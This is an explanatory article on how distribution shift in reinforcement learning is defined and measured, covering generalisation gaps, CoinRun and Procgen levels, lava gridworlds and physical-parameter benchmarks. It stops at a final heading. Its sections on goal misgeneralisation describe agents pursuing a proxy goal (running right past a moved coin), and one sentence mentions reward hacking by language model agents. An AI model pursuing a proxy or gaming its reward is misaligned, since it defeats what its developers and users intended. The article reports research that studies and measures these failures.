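# Measuring distribution shift between training and test environments in reinforcement learning

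## What changes between training and test, and what is measured

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator or a real road. Developers often train it in one environment and then test or use it in another, and the difference between the two is called distribution shift. Even small differences can matter. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point to agents that did badly in slightly altered versions of their training environment, or failed merely because a new random seed changed the starting conditions. To measure a shift, an experimenter has to know which part of the interaction between agent and environment changed, and has to measure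 the size of that change separately from the drop in performance it caused.

### States, actions and rewards

For a self-driving car, the environment's state at each time step includes everything relevant, such as the car's position and speed, the positions of other cars, and whether the road is wet. The agent rarely has access to the full state. It receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number (perhaps +10 for arriving and −100 for a collision). The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. For example, braking on a wet road might stop the car in time with probability 0.9.

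A Markov decision process is a mathematical model consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent receives observations instead of the state itself, the model also includes a rule for how states produce observations, and it is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

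The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode (one run from start to finish). Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full if it comes on the next step and as 7.29 if it comes three steps later. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, note that discounting is useful for training, but that people commonly set γ to 1 when measuring an agent's performance. At test, the experimenter normally freezes the policy so that it stops learning, and averages its return over many episodes.

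### Five places where a shift can enter

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the joint probability of everything that happens in one step: the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. They split it into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

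The upright bar means "given". From left to right, the factors follow the order of events: a state produces an observation, the policy produces an action, the environment moves to its next state, and a reward arrives. The last two factors omit the observation because, given the state and the action, it doesn't affect the next state or the reward; ice, for example, makes a car skid whether or not the camera detects it.

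The state has its own distribution only at the start of an episode; after that, the dynamics produce each state from the previous one. The five shift components are therefore the starting state, the observations, the execution of the policy, the dynamics and the reward. Wibowo and colleagues define a distributional shift as a difference in the joint probability that comes from a change in at least one of these components.

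The starting state shifts when a car trained in one city begins its journeys in another. The observations shift when a mechanic moves the camera from the roof to the bumper, because the same street then yields a different image. The dynamics shift when a new road surface changes how far the car slides when it brakes. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023) gives a simple example of a shift in the reward, in which the developers trained the agent to get apples but the user wants any fruit. A pear that earned nothing in training now has value, even though only the reward has changed.

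The execution of a policy can change even when the network's weights are fixed, as happens with language models. The model is the policy, and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers commonly generate text with one software engine and compute training updates with another, and the two round numbers differently and add them in a different order. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines on one sentence, with identical weights. After the words "The problem states", the generating engine continued with "that", while in the training engine the most likely continuation was a colon and a new line, with a probability of about 56%. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace such disagreements to the coarse rounding of the popular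 number format BF16. The next number above 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and about 1.001 in the alternative format FP16.

Most of the known damage occurs when the mismatch feeds back into learning. In one training run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with mismatched engines, while in a run with matched engines it rose to 0.753. But when Qi and colleagues ran one finished model in three number formats, its score on competition mathematics questions hardly changed (50.4, 50.6 and 51.5).

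A cruder change in how a trained policy is run can do far more harm. The network outputs a probability for each action, and at test the agent can either sample from those probabilities, as in training, or always take the most likely action. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares the two methods using the same trained networks on Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program. In the game miner, sampling gave an average score of 5.93 on new levels. Always taking the most likely action gave 0.60, which is worse than the 1.17 from pressing buttons at random.

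How a change is classified depends partly on what counts as the state. Kirk and colleagues classify changes in weather and lighting as changes in observations. Wibowo and colleagues put weather that stays fixed for an episode under the starting state, lights that move during the episode under dynamics, and only changes to the camera itself under observations. They also count noise added to an action as a change in dynamics, because their *a* is the action before noise is added. These classifications are conventions, but two papers that report robustness to "observation shift" may have changed different things, so the description of the change matters more than its label.

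### When the data change and the environment doesn't

The states an agent visits can change because the environment has changed or because its policy has. Suppose the car's logs contain many more motorway scenes this month than last month. A bridge closure may have cut off the side-street routes, which would be a change in the dynamics. Or the policy may have kept learning and now takes the motorway more often because it is faster, while the environment has stayed the same.

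Wibowo and colleagues look for shift in what generates the visited states, rather than in the states themselves. In their example, obstacles move by one cell at every step under a fixed rule. Each step looks different from the last, but there is no shift because the rule stays the same. There would be a shift if the obstacles began to move randomly or by two cells.

This definition is narrower than common usage. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, researchers often use "distributional shift" to mean that the finished policy goes to states the record hardly covers. This problem can arise even when the environment does not change. The narrower definition seems right for measuring how far apart two environments are.

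The environment can also change while the data look the same. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts each episode on either the left or the right. At first, 70% of episodes begin on the left, and the camera shows the correct side. After the shift, only 30% begin on the left, and the camera swaps the two sides, so an agent on the right sees "left". The agent therefore observes "left" 70% of the time both before and after the shift. Two components have changed, but the distribution of observations is identical. A monitor using only the camera feed would not detect the change until the agent moved and its movements appeared mirrored.

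### New levels and new kinds of level

Experimenters usually train and test on collections of environments. Kirk and colleagues describe each environment by its context, a seed or list of parameters that determines everything about it, such as the layout of a level, the strength of gravity or the colour of a wall. The context stays constant within an episode and varies between episodes.

Testing is in-distribution if the test contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts. In the standard Procgen protocol, for example, the agent trains on 200 randomly chosen levels and is tested on the full range of levels from the same generator, most of which it has not seen. Some shift remains even here, because 200 levels are only a sample of what the generator can make. Testing is out-of-distribution if the test contexts come from a different distribution, as when a policy trained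 in a simulator controls a real robot. Irpan and Song call the error in the first case out-of-sample error and in the second out-of-distribution error. Changes during a run are a separate matter, for which Wibowo and colleagues have a shift adaptation score.

### Intensity, distance and loss

Shift intensity is the value of the setting that the experimenter changes, such as the standard deviation of added noise or the angle of a camera. It is easy to report but hard to compare, because the same value can be a large change to one quantity and a small change to another. For example, noise of 0.1 is large for a joint angle that varies by 0.2 but negligible for a distance that varies by 50. Wibowo and colleagues caution that the same amount of noise may not be an equally strong change when added to observations as when added to actions, and that different benchmarks don't define "easy" and "hard"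 settings on a common scale.

Environment distance is a number computed from the two environments, without using any trained agent's score. A basic component is the total variation distance between two probability distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. In the camera example, which has two possible starting positions, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 before the shift and 0.3 after it, so the distance between the two starting distributions is 0.4. Adding the absolute differences over all outcomes and halving the sum gives the same result, (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4.

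The distance depends on which variables are compared. For observations alone, it is |0.7 − 0.7| = 0. For states and observations together, it is 1, because the only possible pairs before the shift were (left, "left") and (right, "right"), and neither can occur after it. The same shift therefore has a distance of 0, 0.4 or 1, so a paper that reports a distance has to name the variables.

Total variation also does not account for how different the outcomes are. If every wall is red in training, then switching to all pink walls or all blue walls at test gives a distance of 1 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance, which some of the later measures use, also accounts for how far apart the outcomes are.

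Performance loss is how much worse a particular agent performs because of the change, so it depends on the agent as much as on the environments. A policy that ignores wall colour loses nothing from a colour shift at distance 1. A policy that takes one bridge on every trip may crash each time if that bridge ices over, even though the dynamics are the same nearly everywhere else. A degradation curve plots the results of repeating the test at several intensities or distances.

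Some of the loss may come from the environments rather than from poor learning. Kirk and colleagues point out that the test set may be harder. Irpan and Song note that in many simulated robot tasks the observation contains only the positions and velocities of the joints, so the agent cannot work out the strength of gravity from a single observation. The best action under low gravity differs from the best action under high gravity, so no policy that reacts only to the present observation can be optimal in both. An agent with a memory might infer the gravity from the results of its last few movements.

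One way to separate avoidable from unavoidable loss is to train a second agent on the test environments and measure its performance there. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), using language models and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy on the test problems was 74.04% after reinforcement learning on the training problems and 74.00% after reinforcement learning on the test problems themselves. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, accuracy was 42.0% after training on the training problems and 64.2% after training on the test problems. Chen and colleagues conclude from the reinforcement learning results that the benchmark is no longer informative about generalisation, since an agent gains nothing from training on the test problems.

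### Three ways to write the gap

Performance in training minus performance at test is the generalisation gap. It comes in an absolute, a relative and a normalised form:

absolute gap = training return − test return

relative gap = (training return − test return) / training return

normalised gap = normalised training score − normalised test score

The normalised score places a return on a scale between two reference policies. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper of that title, uses the form

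normalised score = (return − random return) / (optimal return − random return)

so that 0 means no better than random actions and 1 means as good as the best known policy. Wibowo and colleagues use fixed lower and upper bounds for the task instead, which works with negative returns as well: a return of −100 on a scale from −1,000 to 0 becomes 0.90.

Suppose agent A has a return of 100 in training and 60 at test, and agent B has 50 and 40. Random actions earn 20 in both environments, and the best possible policy earns 120.

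| Agent | Training | Test | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |

B has the smaller gap on every measure, but A is still the better agent in the test environment, by 20 points. The reference values can also change the comparison. If no agent could earn more than 60 in the test environment, A's score there is already the best possible, and its gap comes from the harder environment. Each environment then needs its own random and optimal reference values.

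This pattern appears in results that Wibowo and colleagues recalculated for a simulated robot hand whose surroundings change colour at test, using approximate training scores from published learning curves. Under a mild colour change, an agent trained with a method called SRM fell from 67% success to 59%, a relative loss of 12%. An agent trained with SGQN fell from 89% to 62%, a loss of 30%, but still finished three points ahead. Under a stronger change, SRM led by 37% to 32%. SRM's smaller loss was therefore useful to know, even though choosing an agent by it would have been wrong for the mild change. Kirk and colleagues take roughly this view. They put test performance first and treat the gap as a second number that can break ties or help a user who cares more about predictable performance than about the highest average.

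Relative gaps have their own weakness because they depend on where the scoring scale has its zero. If the task designer gives every agent a bonus of 100 per episode, A's return goes from 200 to 160 and its relative loss drops from 40% to 20%, with no change in behaviour. Negative returns cause a worse problem. In a driving simulator, one method in the same recalculation fell from about 90 to −0.1, a relative loss of slightly more than 100%.

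### Why the raw scores have to be there

Kirk and colleagues observe that an agent acting at random in both environments will tend to have a gap of about zero, so it would look perfectly robust if judged by the gap alone. A nonzero gap can also mislead. In the Procgen game heist, Keshari measured a score of 4.42 on the training levels and 2.88 on new ones, a gap of 1.54. Random actions scored 3.15 on the new levels. The agent's score there was statistically indistinguishable from chance, so the gap can't measure how much of its skill carried over.

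Longer training, in a somewhat different configuration, raised the training score to 6.94 and left the score on new levels at 3.00, near chance. The gap grew to 3.94 because the agent improved only on levels it had already seen. Someone who had only the two gaps would probably conclude, wrongly, that the extra training had made the agent generalise worse.

Keshari advises reporting the random score on both sets of levels beside every gap. These scores take minutes to measure. The report should also state whether the agent sampled its actions or always took the most likely one, and the experimenter should fix the random choice of test levels in advance, because that choice can change the result. When Keshari compared two network designs on heist, whether their test scores differed significantly depended on which of three random draws of levels was used (p-values ranged from 0.028 to 0.27).

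## CoinRun: unseen levels and a moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. Researchers at OpenAI built it to find out how well agents play levels they have never seen. The most common benchmarks of the time tested agents in the same environments they had trained in, so an agent could score well by memorising. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) described the game and the first results.

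The character dies if it hits an obstacle. The only reward is for getting the coin, and an episode ends when the character gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. A program builds each level from a seed, with a difficulty from 1 to 3 that affects its size and the number of obstacles. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are about 4.3 billion seeds. Experimenters can therefore choose exactly how many levels an agent trains on and still have plenty of new ones for the test.

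### From 100 training levels to 16,000

Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new random level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The researchers then froze the policies and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

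They did this with two neural networks, Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. Nature-CNN is a small, three-layer image-processing network that earlier researchers had used for Atari games. The table gives the percentage of levels each network solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
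| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, Nature-CNN and the deeper network both solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of the new ones, so the deeper network had no advantage. With 4,000 training levels, the gap between success on training levels and new levels was 1.8 points for the deeper network and 11.8 for Nature-CNN.

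As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the gap between Nature-CNN's training and test scores shrank by 31 points. About a third of that came from a lower training score, because the small network could no longer memorise all the levels.

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues also tested IMPALA-CNN agents with added memory in randomly generated mazes. After training on 8,000 mazes, these agents solved 98.5% of the training mazes and 83.3% of new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

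Regularisation, meaning changes to training that discourage memorising, also improved generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues trained IMPALA-CNN on 500 CoinRun levels and tried penalising large network weights, randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout), covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles, and rescaling the signals inside the network (batch normalisation). All four helped, though dropout helped less than the weight penalty. Combining the weight penalty, rectangles and batch normalisation gave only slightly better test scores than the best of the three alone, so they may all address much the same problem.

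Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour worked better still. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training or gave it a larger bonus for varied choices. This probably helped because a memorised sequence of moves stops working once one of the moves changes. However, these runs lasted 512 million steps, twice as long as the runs with the weight penalty, so the comparison isn't quite even.

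### Why a finite set of levels leaves a gap

Because the generator stays the same, this gap comes entirely from training on a finite sample of its levels. Total variation distance is a poor guide to the gap's size because it doesn't account for what the levels have in common, which an agent can use. If each seed counts as a separate outcome, the distance between 100 training levels and the full set of 2³² is 1 − 100/2³², or about 0.99999998. With 16,000 levels, the distance is still about 0.999996, but the gap for IMPALA-CNN falls from 32.8 points to 0.3.

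*Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) compares an overfitted agent to a speed-runner, a player who races through a familiar level from memory. The agent must first recognise the level. It may do so from the background picture, or because no other training level has two enemies before the first platform. Bertran and colleagues prove that a policy relying only on the general rules of the game may get a lower return on the training levels than one that recognises them. Training for the highest return can therefore favour memorising. As the number of training levels grows, the agent's experience comes closer to the general rules, and it gains less from recognising individual levels.

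In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 200 levels of each of 16 games, then trained a simple classifier to guess the current level from the activity in one layer of the network. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Across games and training methods, networks whose layer held more information about the level tended to have larger gaps between training and test performance (a correlation of 0.6).

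Garcin and colleagues also use an upper bound on the gap that Bertran and colleagues derived:

gap ≤ √(2D² · I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range of possible expected returns. I is the mutual information between the policy and the level, which measures how much the agent's actions reveal about which level it is in. If I stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the bound.

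### How researchers use Procgen now

The 16 games in that study make up Procgen, which Cobbe and other researchers introduced as a successor to CoinRun. Procgen includes a version of CoinRun along with games such as heist and miner. Recent work still uses the standard protocol of 200 training levels. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), the test levels start where the training levels end, so the two never overlap. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also uses 200 training levels, but its agents learn inside a world model, a neural network that imitates the game, which the researchers built from a million recorded steps per game. The agents are still tested on unseen levels.

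Other papers depart from this protocol. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains each CoinRun agent on only 20 levels, for 150,000 steps, and tests it on 500 new ones. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents on 200 levels, half easy and half hard, and reports scores from those same levels. That is a reasonable way to compare how well algorithms learn, but it does not measure generalisation. Readers therefore need to know which levels a Procgen score came from in order to interpret it.

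The timing of the measurement also matters. Keshari inspected the code behind 12 Procgen papers and found that 11 test agents on unseen levels. Six of these report a running average collected while the agent was still learning, so their scores combine results from several versions of the policy. All 11 sample actions when testing agents that learn a policy directly, but nine don't set this explicitly in their test code.

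To compare games, researchers often normalise Procgen returns with fixed reference values for each game. For CoinRun in easy mode, a return of 5 counts as 0 and a return of 10 counts as 1. The lower value comes from a policy trained without seeing the screen. The coin is worth 10, so this policy collects it in about half of the levels. Uniformly random actions earn 3.28 on new levels in Keshari's measurements, or −0.34 after normalisation.

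Keshari trained CoinRun agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps. They scored 5.74 on the training levels and 5.72 on new ones, a much smaller gap than the 33 points Cobbe and colleagues found with 100 levels. But Keshari's agents solved only 57% of their training levels, so they probably hadn't learned enough to overfit.

### When training draws its levels unevenly

So far, each training level has been equally likely to come up. Some methods instead choose levels according to how the agent is doing. In Prioritised Level Replay, for example, the agent more often replays levels where it badly mispredicted its return. This can help it learn faster and overfit less, but it also makes the agent train on a different distribution of levels from the one it will be tested on.

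Garcin and colleagues measure the resulting loss with what they call the ShiftGap:

ShiftGap = Σ P(i) · V(i) − (1/n) · Σ V(i)

P(i) is the probability that training selects level i, V(i) is the policy's expected return on that level, and both sums run over the n training levels. The first term is the average return under the uneven distribution, and the second is the unweighted average. If training selects all levels equally often, the ShiftGap is zero.

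Suppose an agent trains on two levels and earns 10 on the first and 4 on the second. If training selects the first level 75% of the time, the weighted average is 8.5 and the plain average is 7, so the ShiftGap is 1.5. If the agent earns 6 on new levels, the ordinary generalisation gap is 7 − 6 = 1. The total drop from 8.5 to 6 is the sum of the two gaps. The ShiftGap can be computed without test levels, but returns must be comparable across levels. Otherwise, it may only reflect that some levels offer more reward.

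The Procgen game Miner illustrates why the separation is useful. Prioritising levels by prediction error reduced the ordinary gap only because the agent scored lower on the training levels when they were weighted equally, and its score on new levels did not improve. The agent did about as well as one trained on all levels equally when the training levels were weighted by its own uneven distribution. The ShiftGap matched the difference between the two agents' scores on the training levels, within measurement error. Adding more training levels did not solve the problem.

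Methods that generate new levels can make the shift larger. Garcin and colleagues built a navigation task in which green moss tends to lie near the goal and orange lava far from it. The agent sees only the squares next to it, so the best approach is to follow the moss. They gave each method 512 levels or let it generate its own. Agents trained with the established level-generating methods had low test scores. Their ordinary gaps were small because they also did badly on the original 512 levels. Many of the generated levels did not follow the rule that moss tends to lie near the goal.

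Garcin and colleagues' method, DRED, learns to imitate the original levels, then generates new ones and trains agents on a mix of both. On unseen levels, its agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method.

### Moving the lava by one cell

In all of these tests, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) instead tested agents on a layout they had not seen in training. Its environments are small grids on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. In the lava world, the agent has to cross a bridge beside a lake of lava to reach a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, and each step gives a reward of −1. At test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower than in training.

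Rainbow and A2C, two then-recent algorithms, trained for a million steps on the original layout and had average returns of −72.5 and −78.5 on the shifted layouts. Some agents ran straight into the lava. Others bumped into the same wall for all 100 steps allowed, which lost them 100 points.

The agents could see the entire board, so they had enough information to avoid the lava. But the lava never moved in training, so they could succeed by memorising a route without looking at it. Leike and colleagues deliberately used a single training layout, because if the agents had trained on many, the shifted one would have been another sample from the training distribution. They suggest that an agent could either watch where the lava is and react, or choose a route that stays as far from the lava as possible in case something changes.

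*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the agent's observations to its own coordinates, so it cannot see that the layout has changed. To avoid danger, the agent depends on a shield, a separate component that replaces unsafe actions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models did very badly in the distributional shift environment at first. After reinforcement learning, their validation scores rose along with their training scores.

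### Moving the coin

The agents in the lava world mostly failed to do anything sensible. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a different kind of failure in Procgen's version of CoinRun. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right end. At test, they put the coin in a random place the character could reach. The obstacles, controls and reward stayed the same.

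The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "move right" and "get the coin" had led to the same behaviour, and the agents had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

They suggest two necessary conditions. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, and a substitute goal has to correlate with the real one in training but not at test. The lava world did not meet the first condition, because its agents had seen only one layout.

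Counting collected coins is a poor way to measure the problem, because a character running to the right will often hit a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that an agent trained in the usual way collected 59.13% of the moved coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The researchers think the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. The trained agent showed no sign of seeking the coin and kept moving past it.

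Agents can hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. This gives the failure rate of a policy that ignores the coin completely. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it and reached the end slightly less often than such a policy would.

The failure rate fell sharply when the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, and it fell further as they raised the percentage. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels in which moving right is not the same as getting the coin. Randomizing the coin in 2% of levels reduces the total variation distance between the training and test coin positions by only 2%, so the failure rate fell much more than the change in distance would suggest.

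Random placement across the whole level may not be necessary. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and at test it could find coins anywhere.

The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear in increasingly large regions around the corner. Results improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

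The training method may also matter. When only a few levels reveal the difference between two goals, an agent can do badly on those levels and still have a high average return. An alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training nearly maximises average return, but not when it nearly minimises the largest expected regret. In the paper's gridworld tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policies that the theory calls for.

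### Lost skill or wrong goal

A drop in return doesn't show whether an agent has lost its skill or is competently pursuing something else. Suppose two agents each collect the moved coin in 50 of 100 levels. In the other 50, the first agent falls into pits or gets stuck, while the second runs past the coin and reaches the end. Both have an average return of 5. If their training scores are also equal, every version of the generalisation gap is the same for both.

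The simplest remedy is to record how each episode ends. Langosco and colleagues count two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. In goal misgeneralisation, it misses the coin and reaches the end. They measured capability failures on training levels and goal misgeneralisation on levels with a moved coin. Recording both on the same test levels would be cleaner, since the two failure rates and the rate of collected coins would then add up to 100%.

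These counts show that the agent reached the end, but not whether it was trying to move right or to reach the final wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, so "move right" is the better description.

The same network also contained a critic, which predicts future reward and helps train the policy. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the real goal, so the critic's values would have been a misleading guide to what the agent would do.

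Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, based on earlier work by Orseau and others, that compares two explanations of an agent's path. Under the "agent" explanation, the agent mostly moves towards some goal, with occasional random moves. Under the "device" explanation, a fixed rule determines each move from the kind of cell ahead. For each explanation, they average the probability of the observed path over all possible goals or rules. If the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the path more probable than the device explanation does, they classify the failure as goal misgeneralisation.

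They tried this on a board of 20 by 20 cells. In the table, a smaller negative log probability means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders randomly from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
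| Finds the goal in its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly distinguished the wandering path from the path to the wrong place. However, the researchers generated these paths themselves to represent each kind of behaviour, so the result does not show that the method works on trained networks. They also acknowledge that a sensible range of possible goals is hard to specify for a complex environment, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

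A more practical approach is to offer the agent a choice. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026) did this on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps, which shows when an agent has stopped pursuing either object effectively.

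Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Their agents tended to follow shape more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem, so one test pair is weak evidence of which features an agent will follow in general. Agents trained first on one object and then on another often remained attracted to features of the first, even if the second had none of them.

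## Physical parameters inside and outside the training range

An experimenter can train an agent on one range of masses, lengths or frictions and test it at known distances outside that range. This isn't possible with the seeds of CoinRun levels, which are only labels, so level 500 is no closer to level 501 than to level 9,000. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark that varies physical parameters in six simulated control tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, and in MountainCar, a car must climb a hill. Acrobot and Pendulum involve swinging or balancing a pendulum. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot learns to walk, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot does the same.

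### Default, random and extreme settings

Each task has three versions. The deterministic version always uses the default parameters. The random version draws new values at the start of each episode from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version draws them from just below or just above that range. The values then stay fixed for the episode, unlike noise added at every step. These are the settings for Hopper, where power is a factor that multiplies the forces at the joints:

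| Parameter | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 |

Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default values would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The widths of the ranges therefore already reflect how much performance agents tend to lose, and they aren't comparable across tasks.

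Training an agent on each of the three versions and testing it on all three gives nine combinations. For each, Packer and colleagues measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent met a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres in Hopper or balancing the pole for 195 time steps in CartPole. They preferred this to the return because a heavier torso changes the robot's energy use, and therefore its reward, even if it walks just as far.

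They reduced the nine success rates to three scores. With D, R and E for the three versions, and the training version written first, these are:

default = DD

interpolation = RR

extrapolation = ∛(DR × DE × RE)

The last is the geometric mean of three success rates. If the rates are 80%, 20% and 50%, the geometric mean is 43%, while the ordinary average is 50%. If any rate is zero, the score is zero.

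The extrapolation score combines results from two separately trained agents. DR and DE test an agent trained without variation, and only RE tests an agent trained on a range of parameter values and then tested outside it. A low score could come from either agent, so the separate rates are more informative.

### Standard and specialised methods

Packer and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed for changing environments, EPOpt and RL². EPOpt is meant to make the policy robust. It trains on all of the first 10,000 episodes, then only on the 10% with the lowest rewards. RL² is meant to make the policy adaptable. It uses a network with memory that receives the agent's past actions and rewards, from which it could in principle infer the physics of the current environment. Both methods need an underlying algorithm, so the researchers combined each with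 A2C and with PPO. They trained all agents for 15,000 episodes.

The table shows average success rates over the six tasks, in per cent. The RL² networks have a memory and the others don't.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
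| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that the standard algorithms generalise better overall than the specialised ones. Training on a range of parameters was enough for A2C to do almost as well across that range as it did with fixed parameters.

Much of the table reflects whether an agent learned the task at all, so it is not a clean ranking.

EPOpt with A2C rarely succeeded even at the default settings, so its low extrapolation score is weak evidence about its robustness. A2C's lead in extrapolation depends on Pendulum, whose default version PPO failed to learn. Without Pendulum, the average extrapolation scores are 58.4 for A2C, 58.0 for PPO and 60.2 for EPOpt with PPO.

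EPOpt with PPO also did better than plain PPO in the three tasks with continuous actions. In Hopper, PPO's success rate was 85.5% at the default settings, but its interpolation score was 39.7% and its extrapolation score was 10.4%. EPOpt raised the interpolation score to 80.8% and the extrapolation score to 21.4%.

In MountainCar, PPO scored higher on extrapolation (90.2%) than on interpolation (84.1%), the reverse of the expected order. Packer and colleagues plotted the rewards against the two parameters and found that much of the extreme version was easy, because a strong push gets the car up the hill in few steps. Values outside the training range can therefore make the task easier.

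Later comparisons are also mixed. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), the plain baseline outperformed two specialised methods when a pendulum's mass rose above about 1.6 and when gravity changed in a cart task. A specialised method did best when other parameters changed, such as the length of the cart's pole.

### Familiar values in unfamiliar combinations

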